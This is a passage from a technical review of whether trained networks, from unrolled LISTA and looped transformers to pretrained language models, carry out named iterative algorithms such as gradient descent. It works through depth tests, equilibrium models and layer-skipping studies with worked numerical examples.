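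The update is a rediscovery, at least for one query and one output. It is also related to an iteration that numerical analysts have studied since Schulz's work in 1933. The network found the update without access to this earlier work. Lutz and colleagues contribute by showing that training finds it in several settings, extending it to data split across machines and to projected data, and proving how fast it converges.

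The evidence behind the names also differs in kind:

| Name | Network | Where the match was found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (von Oswald and colleagues) | one layer, linear attention | weights and outputs |
| GD++ (von Oswald and colleagues) | one layer applied twice | weights and outputs |
| GD++ (von Oswald and colleagues) | five separate layers | outputs |
| Preconditioned gradient descent (Ahn and colleagues) | three layers, many weights fixed at zero | weights |
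| Iterative Newton (Fu and colleagues) | 12 layers, softmax and MLPs | errors of retrained readouts |
| EAGLE (Lutz and colleagues) | several layers, linear attention | simplified weights and layer states |

The most precise matches to known algorithms come from networks without softmax or MLPs. The network most like a language model has been matched to an algorithm only by comparing its errors with the algorithm's.

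The more broadly we define any of these names, the less we learn by applying it. If P(k) can be any matrix and can depend on the prompt, "preconditioned gradient descent" excludes almost nothing, because we can turn any non-zero gradient into any change we like by choosing the right matrix. In the two-column example, the first gradient direction is (1, 0.6). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1) turns it into (1, 0), the exact solution, and we could choose another matrix to produce any wrong answer. Even a network that looked up its answers in a table would count as preconditioned gradient descent under this definition.

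The more an algorithm's name restricts P(k), the more we can predict from it about how the method behaves. If P(k) is a number stored in the weights, the method is gradient descent, and it should slow down in proportion to the spread of the curvatures. If P(k) is a matrix stored in the weights, the method should handle uneven data only when the unevenness is the same in every prompt. If a network computes P(k) from the prompt through A − cAAᵀA, with one constant per layer, it should handle new kinds of unevenness but break down when a matrix is much larger than those in training. Calling a method "second-order" restricts only its rate of convergence, not P(k).

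At the other extreme, EAGLE with the exact constants of one trained network describes that network closely but may not describe any other. The formula with its constants left free is between these extremes and is the most useful description of the linear networks. It is specific enough to be proved wrong by measuring the layer states, yet it covers networks that different groups trained on different data. Stating which numbers are stored in the weights and which the network computes from the prompt matters more than whether we call the formula GD++ or EAGLE.

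## Whether the network has learned a rule that can be repeated

An iterative algorithm can run for more steps using the same formula, but a network with K layers may have learned only K operations that together give a good answer, with no sensible way to continue them. Running the network past its trained depth tests whether it has learned a repeatable rule, and doesn't require reading the weights or identifying the algorithm.

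### What the last layer's error leaves open

Training usually scores only the final output. Suppose the task is to return a number x from the measurement b = x, and every layer computes

x(k+1) = m·x(k) + w·b, starting from x(0) = 0.

This is a LISTA layer for one unknown, without thresholding and with the same weights at every layer. After two layers the output is w(1 + m)b, so the training error is zero whenever w = 1/(1 + m). For b = 1, some of these rules behave as follows:

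| Rule | Layer 1 | Layer 2 (scored) | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, w = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m = 0.5, w = 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| m = −0.5, w = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| m = 2, w = 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 | 5 | diverges |

All four have zero training error, so more data or longer training would not favour the first. The loss also does not depend on the layer 1 estimate, which in the third row is as wrong as the starting point. Weight coupling would remove the ambiguity because it requires m = 1 − w, which only the first rule satisfies.

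When each layer has its own weights, a two-layer network has no third layer to run. Running it further means repeating either the last layer or the whole network, and the choice can change the result.

### A LISTA network with idle layers

In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) trained a ten-layer LISTA on greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with a random dictionary of 1,228 columns. The targets were Lasso solutions from 10,000 ISTA iterations, and the loss depended only on the last layer's output. Neither the distance to the solution nor the Lasso objective changed much across the intermediate layers. The researchers conclude that this LISTA can find the solution in two layers.

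LISTA makes this easy because every layer receives b, so the last layer can compute a code directly from b and ignore the output of earlier layers. The starting point may also have exaggerated the effect. Hadou and colleagues started from a random vector of length about 35, while the codes are probably only a few units long if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Most of the initial distance then comes from the random vector, which one layer can discard.

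Training the layers one at a time produced a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues (2018) had found steady improvement from layer to layer with this training, but on simulated data and starting from zero. So training layer by layer does not reliably make each layer improve on the one before.

Hadou and colleagues then constrained each layer to reduce the average distance to the solution by at least 5%. Each constraint has its own penalty weight, which rises during training while the layer violates the constraint. The constrained network reached the same final error as the ordinary one, but its distance to the solution and its Lasso cost fell gradually from layer to layer. When the researchers left only the first layer unconstrained, that layer moved away from the solution, and the remaining layers then moved toward it.

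The constraint also helped when Hadou and colleagues added noise to the images and recomputed the Lasso solutions. The constrained network's error grew slowly with the noise, while the ordinary network's error grew much faster, even when it was trained with noise between its layers.

They also prove that, as layers are added, the gradient repeatedly falls below a certain size. That size is the error from having limited training data divided by ε, the required shrinkage per layer, so with their value of 0.05 it is twenty times that error. The proof assumes that every further layer also meets its constraint, so it applies to deeper networks trained in this way but not to running the ten trained layers a second time.

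A network scored only on its last layer may leave some layers idle, but it can also make steady progress through all its layers. Hadou and colleagues' second test used a five-layer network that fills in the missing centre of a face photograph. The gap filled gradually from layer to layer with or without the constraint.

### Image networks past their trained depth

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, ran the depth test on networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. Each layer takes a gradient step on the measurement error and passes the result through a trained denoising network R:

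x(k+1) = R( x(k) + ηAᵀ(b − Ax(k)) ).

All layers share the same R, so the network can run for any number of steps. Gilton and colleagues trained it for ten. Running it for fewer or more steps lowered the image quality considerably, and their example images show severe artefacts. As in the small table above, sharing weights allowed a longer run, but the extra steps did not help.

A deep equilibrium model avoids this by defining the output as the layer's fixed point, the x that the layer returns unchanged. The loss is computed at that point instead of at the tenth estimate. In the one-number example the fixed point is wb/(1 − m), so equilibrium training could produce m = 0.5 with w = 0.5. With b = 1, that rule gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. Ordinary training at depth two would not produce this rule, because its error after two layers is large.

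A network can be trained at a fixed point without back-propagating through every repetition of the layer, by differentiating the fixed-point equation. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input, a change in the weights moves the fixed point by (I − J)⁻¹ times its direct effect on one layer. In the example J is m, and the factor 1/(1 − m) adds up the effect of all the repetitions. A second fixed-point iteration computes the product with this inverse, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps, whereas in an ordinary unrolled network it grows in proportion to depth.

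The iteration is certain to converge if the layer is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different inputs closer together. Gilton and colleagues prove that the layer in a gradient-descent version of the network is a contraction for small enough steps if R changes its input smoothly enough. Their condition for the version above requires AᵀA to have no zero eigenvalue, which fails whenever there are fewer measurements than pixels. The iterates still appeared to converge in those cases. Contraction guarantees only that the iterates converge to some image, and whether it is the right one depends on training.

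Quality here is peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, for networks with the same kind of layer:

| Task | Unrolled, ten steps | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Deblurring, more noise | 31.64 | 31.87 |
| Deblurring, less noise | 36.92 | 37.84 |
| Random measurements, a quarter of the pixels | 29.65 | 31.51 |
| MRI, a quarter of the data | 32.49 | 33.66 |
| MRI, an eighth of the data | 30.97 | 31.02 |

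Gilton and colleagues say that the equilibrium models consistently outperform the unrolled networks. The one exception in their results is the hardest MRI task with layers built from a different solver, ADMM, where the unrolled network did better, scoring 31.82 against the equilibrium model's 31.38.

The equilibrium model is also slower. On the easier MRI task it took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the unrolled network, even with a method that speeds up convergence by combining earlier iterates. Without that method it took 1.22 seconds and reached only 31.86 decibels, less than the unrolled network. A fixed point does not depend on the method used to find it, so either the runs without acceleration stopped before reaching it or training had produced a different network. *i-DEQ* (2026), which proposes a more stable equilibrium model, still lists the large number of iterations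 as a drawback of the approach.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

A learned solver can be reliable without having learned a rule that can be repeated. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* bounds how often a solver will fail to reach a chosen accuracy after a fixed number of steps on new problems from the same distribution.

One can judge a classical solver's reliability much as a pollster measures opinion, by running the solver on a sample of problems, counting the failures, and computing how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. For example, a solver with a true failure rate above 0.7% would have less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching the required accuracy on all of 1,000 random problems.

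The bound for a trained solver needs a correction, because training has already adapted the solver to the sample. In the PAC-Bayes framework, training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. The bound gets looser the further that distribution moves from one fixed in advance. Training minimises the bound itself, so it balances accuracy on the sample against that distance.

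If the solver ran for ten steps, such a guarantee covers those ten but not an eleventh, and it doesn't cover problems from another distribution. The last three rules in the one-number table would satisfy the guarantee perfectly at two layers.

Safeguarding is another way to guarantee convergence. The solver checks each learned update against a criterion for progress and, if the update fails, takes a step of the classical algorithm instead. Oracle-ISTA works on the same principle, falling back to a step size of 1/L. A safeguarded network converges however long it runs, but that may be due to the fallback, so a depth test reveals little about the trained weights.

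### Looped transformers

A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so a 12-layer model can't simply be run for 20 layers. A looped transformer applies one block repeatedly, as Gilton and colleagues' networks do. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the two on in-context regression with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. Both models used the GPT-2 design with softmax attention. The standard model had 12 layers and 9.48 million parameters, and the looped model had one layer and 0.79 million.

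Two choices in the training mattered for what happened beyond the trained range. One was to add the prompt back to the state before every loop, as LISTA does with b. Without this the error rose quickly once the number of loops passed the number used in training. The other was how many loops to train with. The loss averaged the errors of the last several loops, up to 15. Models trained with few loops tended to diverge afterwards, while models trained with more settled at a stable error:

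| Looped model | Inside the trained range | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 loops | worse than the 12-layer standard model | tends to diverge |
| 20 loops, 15 of them scored | matches the standard model, close to least squares | stable |
| 20 loops, 10 of them scored | not reported separately | diverges |
| 30 loops | error levels off before the last trained loop | stable |

The stability is weaker evidence than it looks. A looped block always does the same thing to the same state, so once the state stops changing, it never changes again. If the state has settled by loop 25, the error will be the same at loop 100. A block that computed the whole answer in its first pass and then left it alone, as the inverse layer does in the two-column example, would also show this stability.

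The results inside the trained range are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained small networks as probes to recover the least-squares solution from the state after each loop. The recovery improved steadily with each loop, whereas in the standard transformer it was best around the tenth layer and then got worse. Here too the training contributed to the steady improvement, because the loss included up to 15 successive outputs and so rewarded good estimates well before the end. The looped model also needed about 20 loops to match a standard model with 8 layers, so one loop does less than one layer.

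The looped model did better than the standard one on sparse problems with three non-zero coefficients. With fewer than ten examples, its error was lower than the Lasso's. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the standard model and 0.00013 for the Lasso. Least squares was exact up to rounding at that point. If the block has converged to a slightly wrong fixed point, more loops would not remove the looped model's remaining error.

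Yang and colleagues also tested the models on changed inputs. The looped model handled inputs with uneven variances better than the standard one, but did worse when they multiplied all inputs by three. They conclude that the looped model did not learn an algorithm that works for any input distribution, and only imitates one on data like its training data.

That conclusion may be too strict, because a network that ran gradient descent with a fixed step size could also fail this test. Multiplying the inputs by three multiplies every curvature by nine. For gradient descent with a stored step size α, the error factor at curvature h then changes from 1 − αh to 1 − 9αh. With αh = 0.5, the factor goes from 0.5 to −3.5, and the iteration diverges. It is unknown whether this happened in a softmax network.

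### Why some loops keep improving

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, trained looped transformers with linear attention on noiseless regression with ten unknowns. When models trained with only two or five loops were run for more, their error kept falling, including on data whose covariance differed from that of the training data. Falling error is better evidence of a repeatable rule than flat error, because it means the network had not finished its computation within the trained number of loops.

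This is partly due to the architecture. Gatmiry and colleagues fixed most of the weights at zero and trained only a preconditioner and an extra vector. They prove that the vector is zero in the best network if the prompts contain enough examples. Each loop is then a preconditioned gradient step, which leaves the true answer unchanged whatever the preconditioner is. The one-number example had this property only with weight coupling. With a shared step, L loops multiply an error component by (1 − αh) to the power L. If that product is smaller than 1 in size, then so is 1 − αh, and every further loop shrinks the component too. So when the extra vector is zero, a good result at the last loop is a reason to expect extra loops to help. On a problem with curvature above 2/α, however, the error grows with every loop.

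Training also sets the preconditioner. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best one is close to the inverse covariance of the inputs, and that an idealised form of gradient descent gets near it when all directions have equal variance. For ten unknowns and two loops, their first result is guaranteed only with about 655 million examples in the prompt. In their experiments, the preconditioner came close to the predicted one even with fewer examples than unknowns. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that their bound on the loss is worse than the loss a single gradient step achieves, and proves a tighter bound under which two or more loops beat one layer.

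*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the learned block "necessarily" runs L iterations of preconditioned gradient descent. That conclusion depends on the zeros that Gatmiry and colleagues imposed, and does not apply to Yang and colleagues' GPT-2 block.

Sharing weights across layers slows convergence but makes the network more robust. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts whose curvatures range from 1 to κ. With the same restricted weights, untied layers can run Chebyshev steps at a depth proportional to √κ, and no network of this form can manage with much less. But the paper also proves that an untied network can overfit, reaching zero training loss and still making a large error after a shift in the data that is exponentially small in the depth.

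The two-column example shows how a network can fit its training problems closely and still do badly on others. The training curvatures are 0.4 and 1.6, and two steps of size 2.5 and 0.625 together remove the error at both. At a curvature of 1, which was not in the training data, they leave 56% of the error with its sign reversed. A loop that repeats a step of size 1 leaves 36% of the error at each training curvature after two passes, and none at a curvature of 1. The loop fits the training problems worse, but its largest error at any curvature from 0.4 to 1.6 is smaller, and more passes reduce it further.

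For looped models, the paper proves that the best weights carry over to most distributions covering the same range of curvatures, provided that large curvatures were common enough in training. But no fixed number of loops works at every scale of the data. For any restricted network with L layers and any regression problem, scaling the data by some factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter. A failure like the one Yang and colleagues saw on scaled inputs must therefore occur at some scale in any such network, including one that runs gradient descent exactly.

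A repeated rule can also be more adaptive than a fixed gradient step. Fu and colleagues construct a transformer that runs Newton's method with the same weights in every layer. It is therefore a looped transformer, and its depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of κ. Ma, Gao and Ng (*NLAFormer*, 2025) build the conjugate gradient method from transformer layers that do basic matrix operations, and they report that training then finds updates that converge faster. These updates may be better rules, or they may suit only the training problems. We can't tell which from accuracy at the trained depth.

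### When a longer run fails

A network can fail the depth test and still run a well-understood algorithm, because the best schedule of gradient step sizes depends on the number of steps. For curvatures from 1 to 9, the two Chebyshev step sizes are 0.460 and 0.128, and together they leave at most 47% of any error component. The best three-step schedule does not begin with these two.

Suppose a two-layer network has learned these steps, with the long one last. Its worst error is 0.47 times the starting size. Repeating the last layer once raises this to 1.48, and repeating it again raises it to 4.65. With the short step last, the two layers compute exactly the same function, but repeating the last layer lowers the worst error to 0.41 and then to 0.36. One network would pass the test and the other would fail because of the order in which training happened to place the steps.

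Repeating the whole pair works in either order and leaves at most 22%. This suggests testing an untied network by rerunning the whole network on its own output, where the architecture allows it. But an algorithm designed for a fixed number of steps can fail this test too. The step sizes that Nagahisa and colleagues trained on true vectors may be an example, because restarting the schedule would put its large early steps right after its small final ones.

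## What this implies for finding named algorithms in ordinary transformers

Every network discussed so far learned to solve one kind of numerical problem. Pretrained language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text and aren't designed to solve equations. They can still pick up a task from examples in a prompt, and some researchers have claimed that they do this by gradient descent. The work on unrolled networks suggests how to test this claim, but language models lack several things that made the earlier tests possible.

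### What a language model lacks

A language model has no source algorithm, so a researcher has to guess the algorithm before testing for it.

An ordinary transformer also has no known objective for its layers to minimise. In sparse recovery, we know the true vector or the Lasso cost, so the error after each layer has a clear meaning. If a prompt contains eight labelled film reviews, it isn't obvious what function the layers would be minimising. Ahn and colleagues note that it is hard even to define mathematically what learning gradient descent for general functions would mean. They worked with linear regression, where the objective is explicit.

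In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the rule that moves a token's state changes at every step (*Chaos in reason*, 2026). Looped language models are easier to study in this respect because they reuse a block of layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each layer in the loop often settles at its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle on every pass. An ordinary model uses each layer only once, so its state can't settle into such a cycle.

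Ordinary transformers also differ in using softmax attention, but this does not rule out gradient descent. In *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers*, Daneshmand (2024) constructs a softmax transformer that uses gradient descent to pair up two sets of points so that the total squared distance between pairs is as small as possible. Sorting a list is a special case. Each layer takes one step using two attention heads, and the softmax denominators act as the step sizes. Each coordinate has its own step size, which changes with the input, so a search for a single stored step size would miss this algorithm.

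The construction needs a specially designed prompt with extra columns that serve as memory. Its guarantee also requires at least 64n³e^(3r/λ)r layers, where n is the number of points, λ is the strength of a smoothing term and r is twice the distance from the starting point to the solution. With four points, the paper's λ of 0.005 and r = 0.1, that is more than 10²⁸ layers. In practice, though, the constructed network roughly sorted a list of four numbers with 2,000 layers. Daneshmand also trained a 20-layer network on lists of seven numbers. Its attention weights approached the correct pairing from layer to layer, and did so fairly well for lists of eight and nine too.

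A language model does many tasks with the same weights, so a solver would have to share its layers with everything else. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the weights of pretrained models do not resemble those constructed to perform gradient descent. If von Oswald and colleagues' construction were scaled to LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero. LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

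I don't find this argument very strong, because the count depends on the coordinates used for the state. In a network made only of attention layers, rotating those coordinates would make the sparse matrices dense without changing the output. Shen and colleagues also ask how a model could divide by the number of examples. Softmax is a partial answer, because its weights sum to one, so small scores give roughly an average.

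### What to look for instead of a textbook algorithm

Training almost always changed the textbook constants in the unrolled networks. Even where, in theory, the deep layers must become ISTA steps, their step sizes are learned. So gradient descent with one constant step, or ISTA with a step of 1/L, is a poor single hypothesis for any trained network. A better hypothesis is a family of algorithms that compute a correction from the residual, with free step sizes, preconditioners and thresholds. Because a family is harder to refute, a researcher should fit its constants on some prompts and test them on others.

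A small family of formulas can also fit a network without matching a named algorithm. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simulated dynamical systems. This is closer to how language models learn than training on prompts of regression examples. A single layer of linear attention learned one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper linear networks, they found a formula that describes each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, and they could mix its weights with the trained ones with almost no loss in performance. But they call the formula convoluted and could not connect it exactly to the algorithm in their theory.

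We should also expect the constants to suit the training data. EAGLE's constants matched the largest matrices in its training batches. Nobody knows what range of inputs a language model's constants would suit, because ordinary text contains few regression problems. A stored step size makes the error grow on prompts whose curvatures are too large for it, so testing outside that range could lead us to wrongly reject gradient descent. Varying the scale of the inputs would help, because a stored step size would let us predict the scale at which the error starts to grow. Normalisation layers complicate this test because they rescale each token's state before attention.

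An algorithm may need to be compared with a block of layers rather than a single layer. Takabe and Wadayama's long steps look like failures until a later short step corrects them. Layers may also do preparatory work. In the sequence models of von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer copies the previous item into the current token, so that each token holds an input together with its target. A search for progress towards the answer would find none in this layer, because the later layers do the optimising. When the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear one, the replacement worked well for every layer except the first, provided that the items had enough dimensions.

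Similar error curves cannot show which of several related algorithms a transformer uses. The same paper compared transformers with three and seven attention layers to three and seven steps of its proposed algorithm, and the errors fell with sequence length in almost exactly the same way. This is better evidence than a fitted curve, because the researchers tuned the algorithm's constants for its own best performance, not to match the network. Still, both the transformers and the algorithm get close to the least-squares prediction, and so would other good methods. Fu and colleagues likewise found that BFGS matched their transformer's layers as steadily as Newton's method did.

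### Whether unrolled networks are a fair guide

A good objection to all of this is that an unrolled network begins with an algorithm's architecture and often with its weights. SLISTA can only be ISTA with different step sizes, and Ahn and colleagues fixed most of their weights at zero so that any remaining values would give preconditioned gradient descent. If such networks end up near a known algorithm, that may be weak evidence of what training produces in a network without these constraints.

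I think the objection is right about half of the inference. The unrolled networks give no reason to think that a language model contains any member of the family, though they show which gradient method to look for if it does contain one. But the objection strengthens the case against textbook constants, because if training moves a network away from the constants it started with, a network that started elsewhere is less likely to arrive at them.

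The small transformers trained from random weights are better evidence that training can produce an iterative solver, since some of them did learn gradient steps. Every sequence in their training data involved linear regression or linear dynamics, so a least-squares solver was close to the best possible predictor. A least-squares solver does not have the same advantage on text. Any search for a named algorithm in a language model therefore has to consider the hypothesis that the model contains no iterative solver at all.

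### In-context learning and fine-tuning

In the best-known claim about real language models, Dai and colleagues (2023) argued that a GPT model given examples in its prompt behaves as if someone had fine-tuned it on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the model's weights by gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same six text classification datasets.

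The comparison measures how the examples change each attention layer's output and how fine-tuning on those examples changes it, then takes the cosine similarity of the two changes. The similarity is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Dai and colleagues scaled the outputs to length one before subtracting, which inflates the score.

For example, adding unrelated, perpendicular noise of length √3 to an original output z of length 1 gives a vector of length 2. Scaling it back to length 1 gives half of z plus half of the noise, and subtracting z leaves −z/2 plus half of the noise. A second, independent noise vector gives the same −z/2 with different noise. Both changes have length 1 and share the part −z/2, so their similarity is 1/4, even though the noise vectors are unrelated. Removing the scaling lowered the average similarity between in-context learning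 and fine-tuning from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the test on models with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. Averaged over the five datasets in this comparison, the trained and untrained models both scored about 0.09. On a corrected measure of how the attention scores change, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Their claim that untrained models do at least as well therefore holds for the first measure but not the second. On both measures, most of the similarity was there before training, so it is not evidence that the model learned to run gradient descent.

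Fine-tuning also differs structurally from a forward pass, because the update to each layer depends on the gradient from all the layers above it, while a layer in a forward pass has access only to the layers below. Deutch and colleagues built a variant of fine-tuning that respects this limit by turning each layer's output directly into a prediction and updating that layer alone. It raised the two average similarities from 0.102 and 0.267 to 0.167 and 0.336, which are still low.

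These results concern gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, while the regression experiments concern gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only in the layers' activations. As Deutch and colleagues stress, people use the same name for both, but evidence against the first does not rule out the second.

Shen and colleagues tested both versions on LLaMA-7B. They gave it one to eight examples from four text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data for 200 passes. To imitate a small internal model, they also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer. They then compared accuracy and the ten most probable output tokens. In-context learning overlapped much less with any kind of fine-tuning than it did with itself when they reordered the examples. Fine-tuning was also less accurate, and needed many more examples to improve:

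| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB (inference) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The difference in accuracy is good evidence that in-context learning is not ordinary fine-tuning run to convergence. The low overlap is weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuned models with different learning rates and numbers of passes also mostly had little overlap with one another, so in-context learning could have low overlap with them and still be gradient descent. LLaMA-7B also has only 32 layers, so a solver that took one step per layer would stop long before 200 passes.

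Shen and colleagues also point out that a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas a language model's output changes with the order of the examples in its prompt. They tested ten orders of eight examples and found that LLaMA's output varied more than the output of models fine-tuned with gradient descent, or with stochastic variants that process examples one after another.

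This rules out exact batch gradient descent, but a layer-by-layer gradient method inside a language model would also depend on order, because each token can read only earlier tokens. In the two-column example, suppose the step is 0.625 and the query row is (1, 1), for which the right answer is 1. Each layer updates every example's residual using only that example and the ones before it, and the query reads both examples. With the row (1, 0.6) first, the residuals after one layer are 0.15 and −0.3, and the prediction after two layers is 1.00. With the row (0, 0.8) first, that row's update doesn't include the other row, so its residual stays at 0 and the prediction is 1.15. The predictions differ even though every layer applies the gradient formula in both cases. In the theory of von Oswald and colleagues, stacking gradient layers under this restriction likewise gives a biased and slower algorithm.

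### Refinement across layers

Other researchers study how a prediction develops with depth, without making claims about gradient descent. Most use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the state after an earlier layer to get a prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers mostly rank very common tokens highest, and that later layers replace these with tokens that fit the context. They call this "Guess-then-Refine". Some of the early guessing may come from the output matrix, which was trained only on the last layer's state.

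*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts how often a layer corrects a wrong prediction and how often it makes a right one wrong, in models that fill in masked tokens. In the later layers, corrections increase more than new errors do. A network can improve its prediction gradually without running a solver, so this pattern is not enough to show that the layers run one, even though it resembles the steady progress of an iterative solver.

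Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did the more useful experiment of skipping a layer and measuring how the later layers respond. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers added to the state. Skipping one in the second half changed this very little and had almost no effect on later tokens, although those layers mattered just as much for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the output distribution and does not compute results for other layers to use.

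An iterative solver should behave differently, because each step depends on the error left by the previous one. Suppose a solver halves its error at every layer, so successive layers add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If we skip the second layer, the third receives twice as much error and adds 1/4 instead of 1/8, and every later contribution doubles too. So "refinement" in the second half of Llama seems to mean something other than correcting a shared error. The solver view could still be right if each layer removed only 10% of the error. Skipping one layer would then raise the later contributions by just 11%, and 40 such layers would still remove more than 98% of the error.

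Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining. Robustness to swapping is consistent with gradient descent, because the order of the steps doesn't affect the result on a quadratic cost. But it is equally consistent with any network that makes small updates. If each layer changes the state by about a tenth, swapping two of them typically changes the result by about a hundredth. Deletion is more informative. In the two-step schedule for curvatures from 1 to 9, deleting the short step leaves up to three times the starting error instead of less than half. A model that depended heavily on steps that compensate for each other in this way would probably lose more accuracy when layers were deleted.

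Lad and colleagues propose that language models go through four stages: combining nearby tokens, building features, forming predictions and sharpening the output. If so, no single rule repeats from the bottom to the top, and a solver could occupy at most part of the network. The network of Xin and colleagues is similar in that its early and late layers do different things.

If harder problems took more iterations, they should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues computed a score that is higher when later layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of reasoning steps a question needed. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found little change with difficulty. It also found that the share of layers in effective use stayed about the same in larger models, and that training for reasoning did not clearly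 increase it. These results are evidence against models solving a problem in successive parts, but not against an unrolled solver, which applies all its layers to every input.

Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to each layer of an independently trained 14-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model ran the smaller one's algorithm for more steps, layer ten of one should match layer ten of the other. This pattern is closer to what happens when training refits a whole schedule to a new number of steps. It would also appear if the layers ran no solver and the larger model spread its computation over more layers, which is how Csordás and colleagues interpret it.

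*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) comes closer to the depth test. It applies a chosen block of layers several times in a frozen language model and reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy. The gains are surprising because the model was trained with each layer applied only once per forward pass. But the method blends the new states with the old to keep them stable, so the gains do not show that the block alone works as a repeatable step.

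*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) proposes that layers act as contractions, pulling prompts about the same concept towards a common region. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that training makes the individual layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, more expansive. Both could be right because a block of layers can shrink differences even if one of its layers enlarges them, as can happen when an algorithm takes a long step and then a short one. Either finding would be consistent with many algorithms, so neither would identify a particular one.

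### The closest case to a named algorithm

No study discussed here identifies a named iterative solver, such as ISTA, gradient descent on a small internal model, or Newton's method, in the layers of a pretrained language model. There does not seem to be an accepted example elsewhere either, though researchers have put far more work into small regression networks than into looking for such solvers in pretrained language models.

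The closest case is temporal difference learning, which predicts future reward and corrects the prediction by its error. If a model expects a total reward of 5, receives 1 and now expects 6 more, the error is 2 (ignoring any discount for later rewards). In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards described in the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a state into a small number of active features, and found features that closely matched these errors. Changing the features also changed the model's later error signals and its estimates of how good each action was.

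Because Demircan and colleagues intervened on the model, their evidence is stronger than any comparison of outputs. But temporal difference learning steps from one event in the prompt to the next, and these steps do not correspond to successive layers. Their results therefore support the idea that a language model can compute the quantities of a known algorithm, but they do not support reading its layers as iterations.

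### A wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance

Suppose that a language model solves regression problems in three layers. The first layer pairs each input with its measurement, the second takes a gradient step of size 1, and the third takes a gradient step of size 1/4. The two gradient steps completely remove the error in directions with curvature 1 or 4. Suppose also that these curvatures were the common ones in training.

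A researcher tests the model on prompts with curvatures 1, 2, 3 and 4 in equal parts, and compares it with gradient descent using the best constant step, 0.4. Each entry is the root mean square error, starting from 1:

| After layer or step | Model | Gradient descent, step 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The model makes no progress in its first layer, gets worse in its second and finishes with more than twice the error. The researcher rejects gradient descent as the model's algorithm, although two of the three layers are exact gradient steps.

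Treating the layers as one block gives the right answer. Two gradient steps multiply the error at curvature h by 1 − sh + ph², where s is the sum of the step sizes and p is their product. The whole block multiplies the error by 0 at curvature 1 and by −0.5 at curvature 2, so s = 1.25 and p = 0.25, which means the step sizes are 1 and 1/4. The formula predicts multipliers of −0.5 at curvature 3 and 0 at curvature 4, which the researcher can check on data not used in the fit.

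Suppose a model runs no iterative solver. Its early layers compute the exact least-squares prediction by some other method and store it in a part of the state that the output matrix does not read. Three later layers then copy 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of that prediction into the part that the output matrix does read. A researcher who applies the model's output matrix after each of these layers would find that the error halves every time, in every direction and on every prompt.

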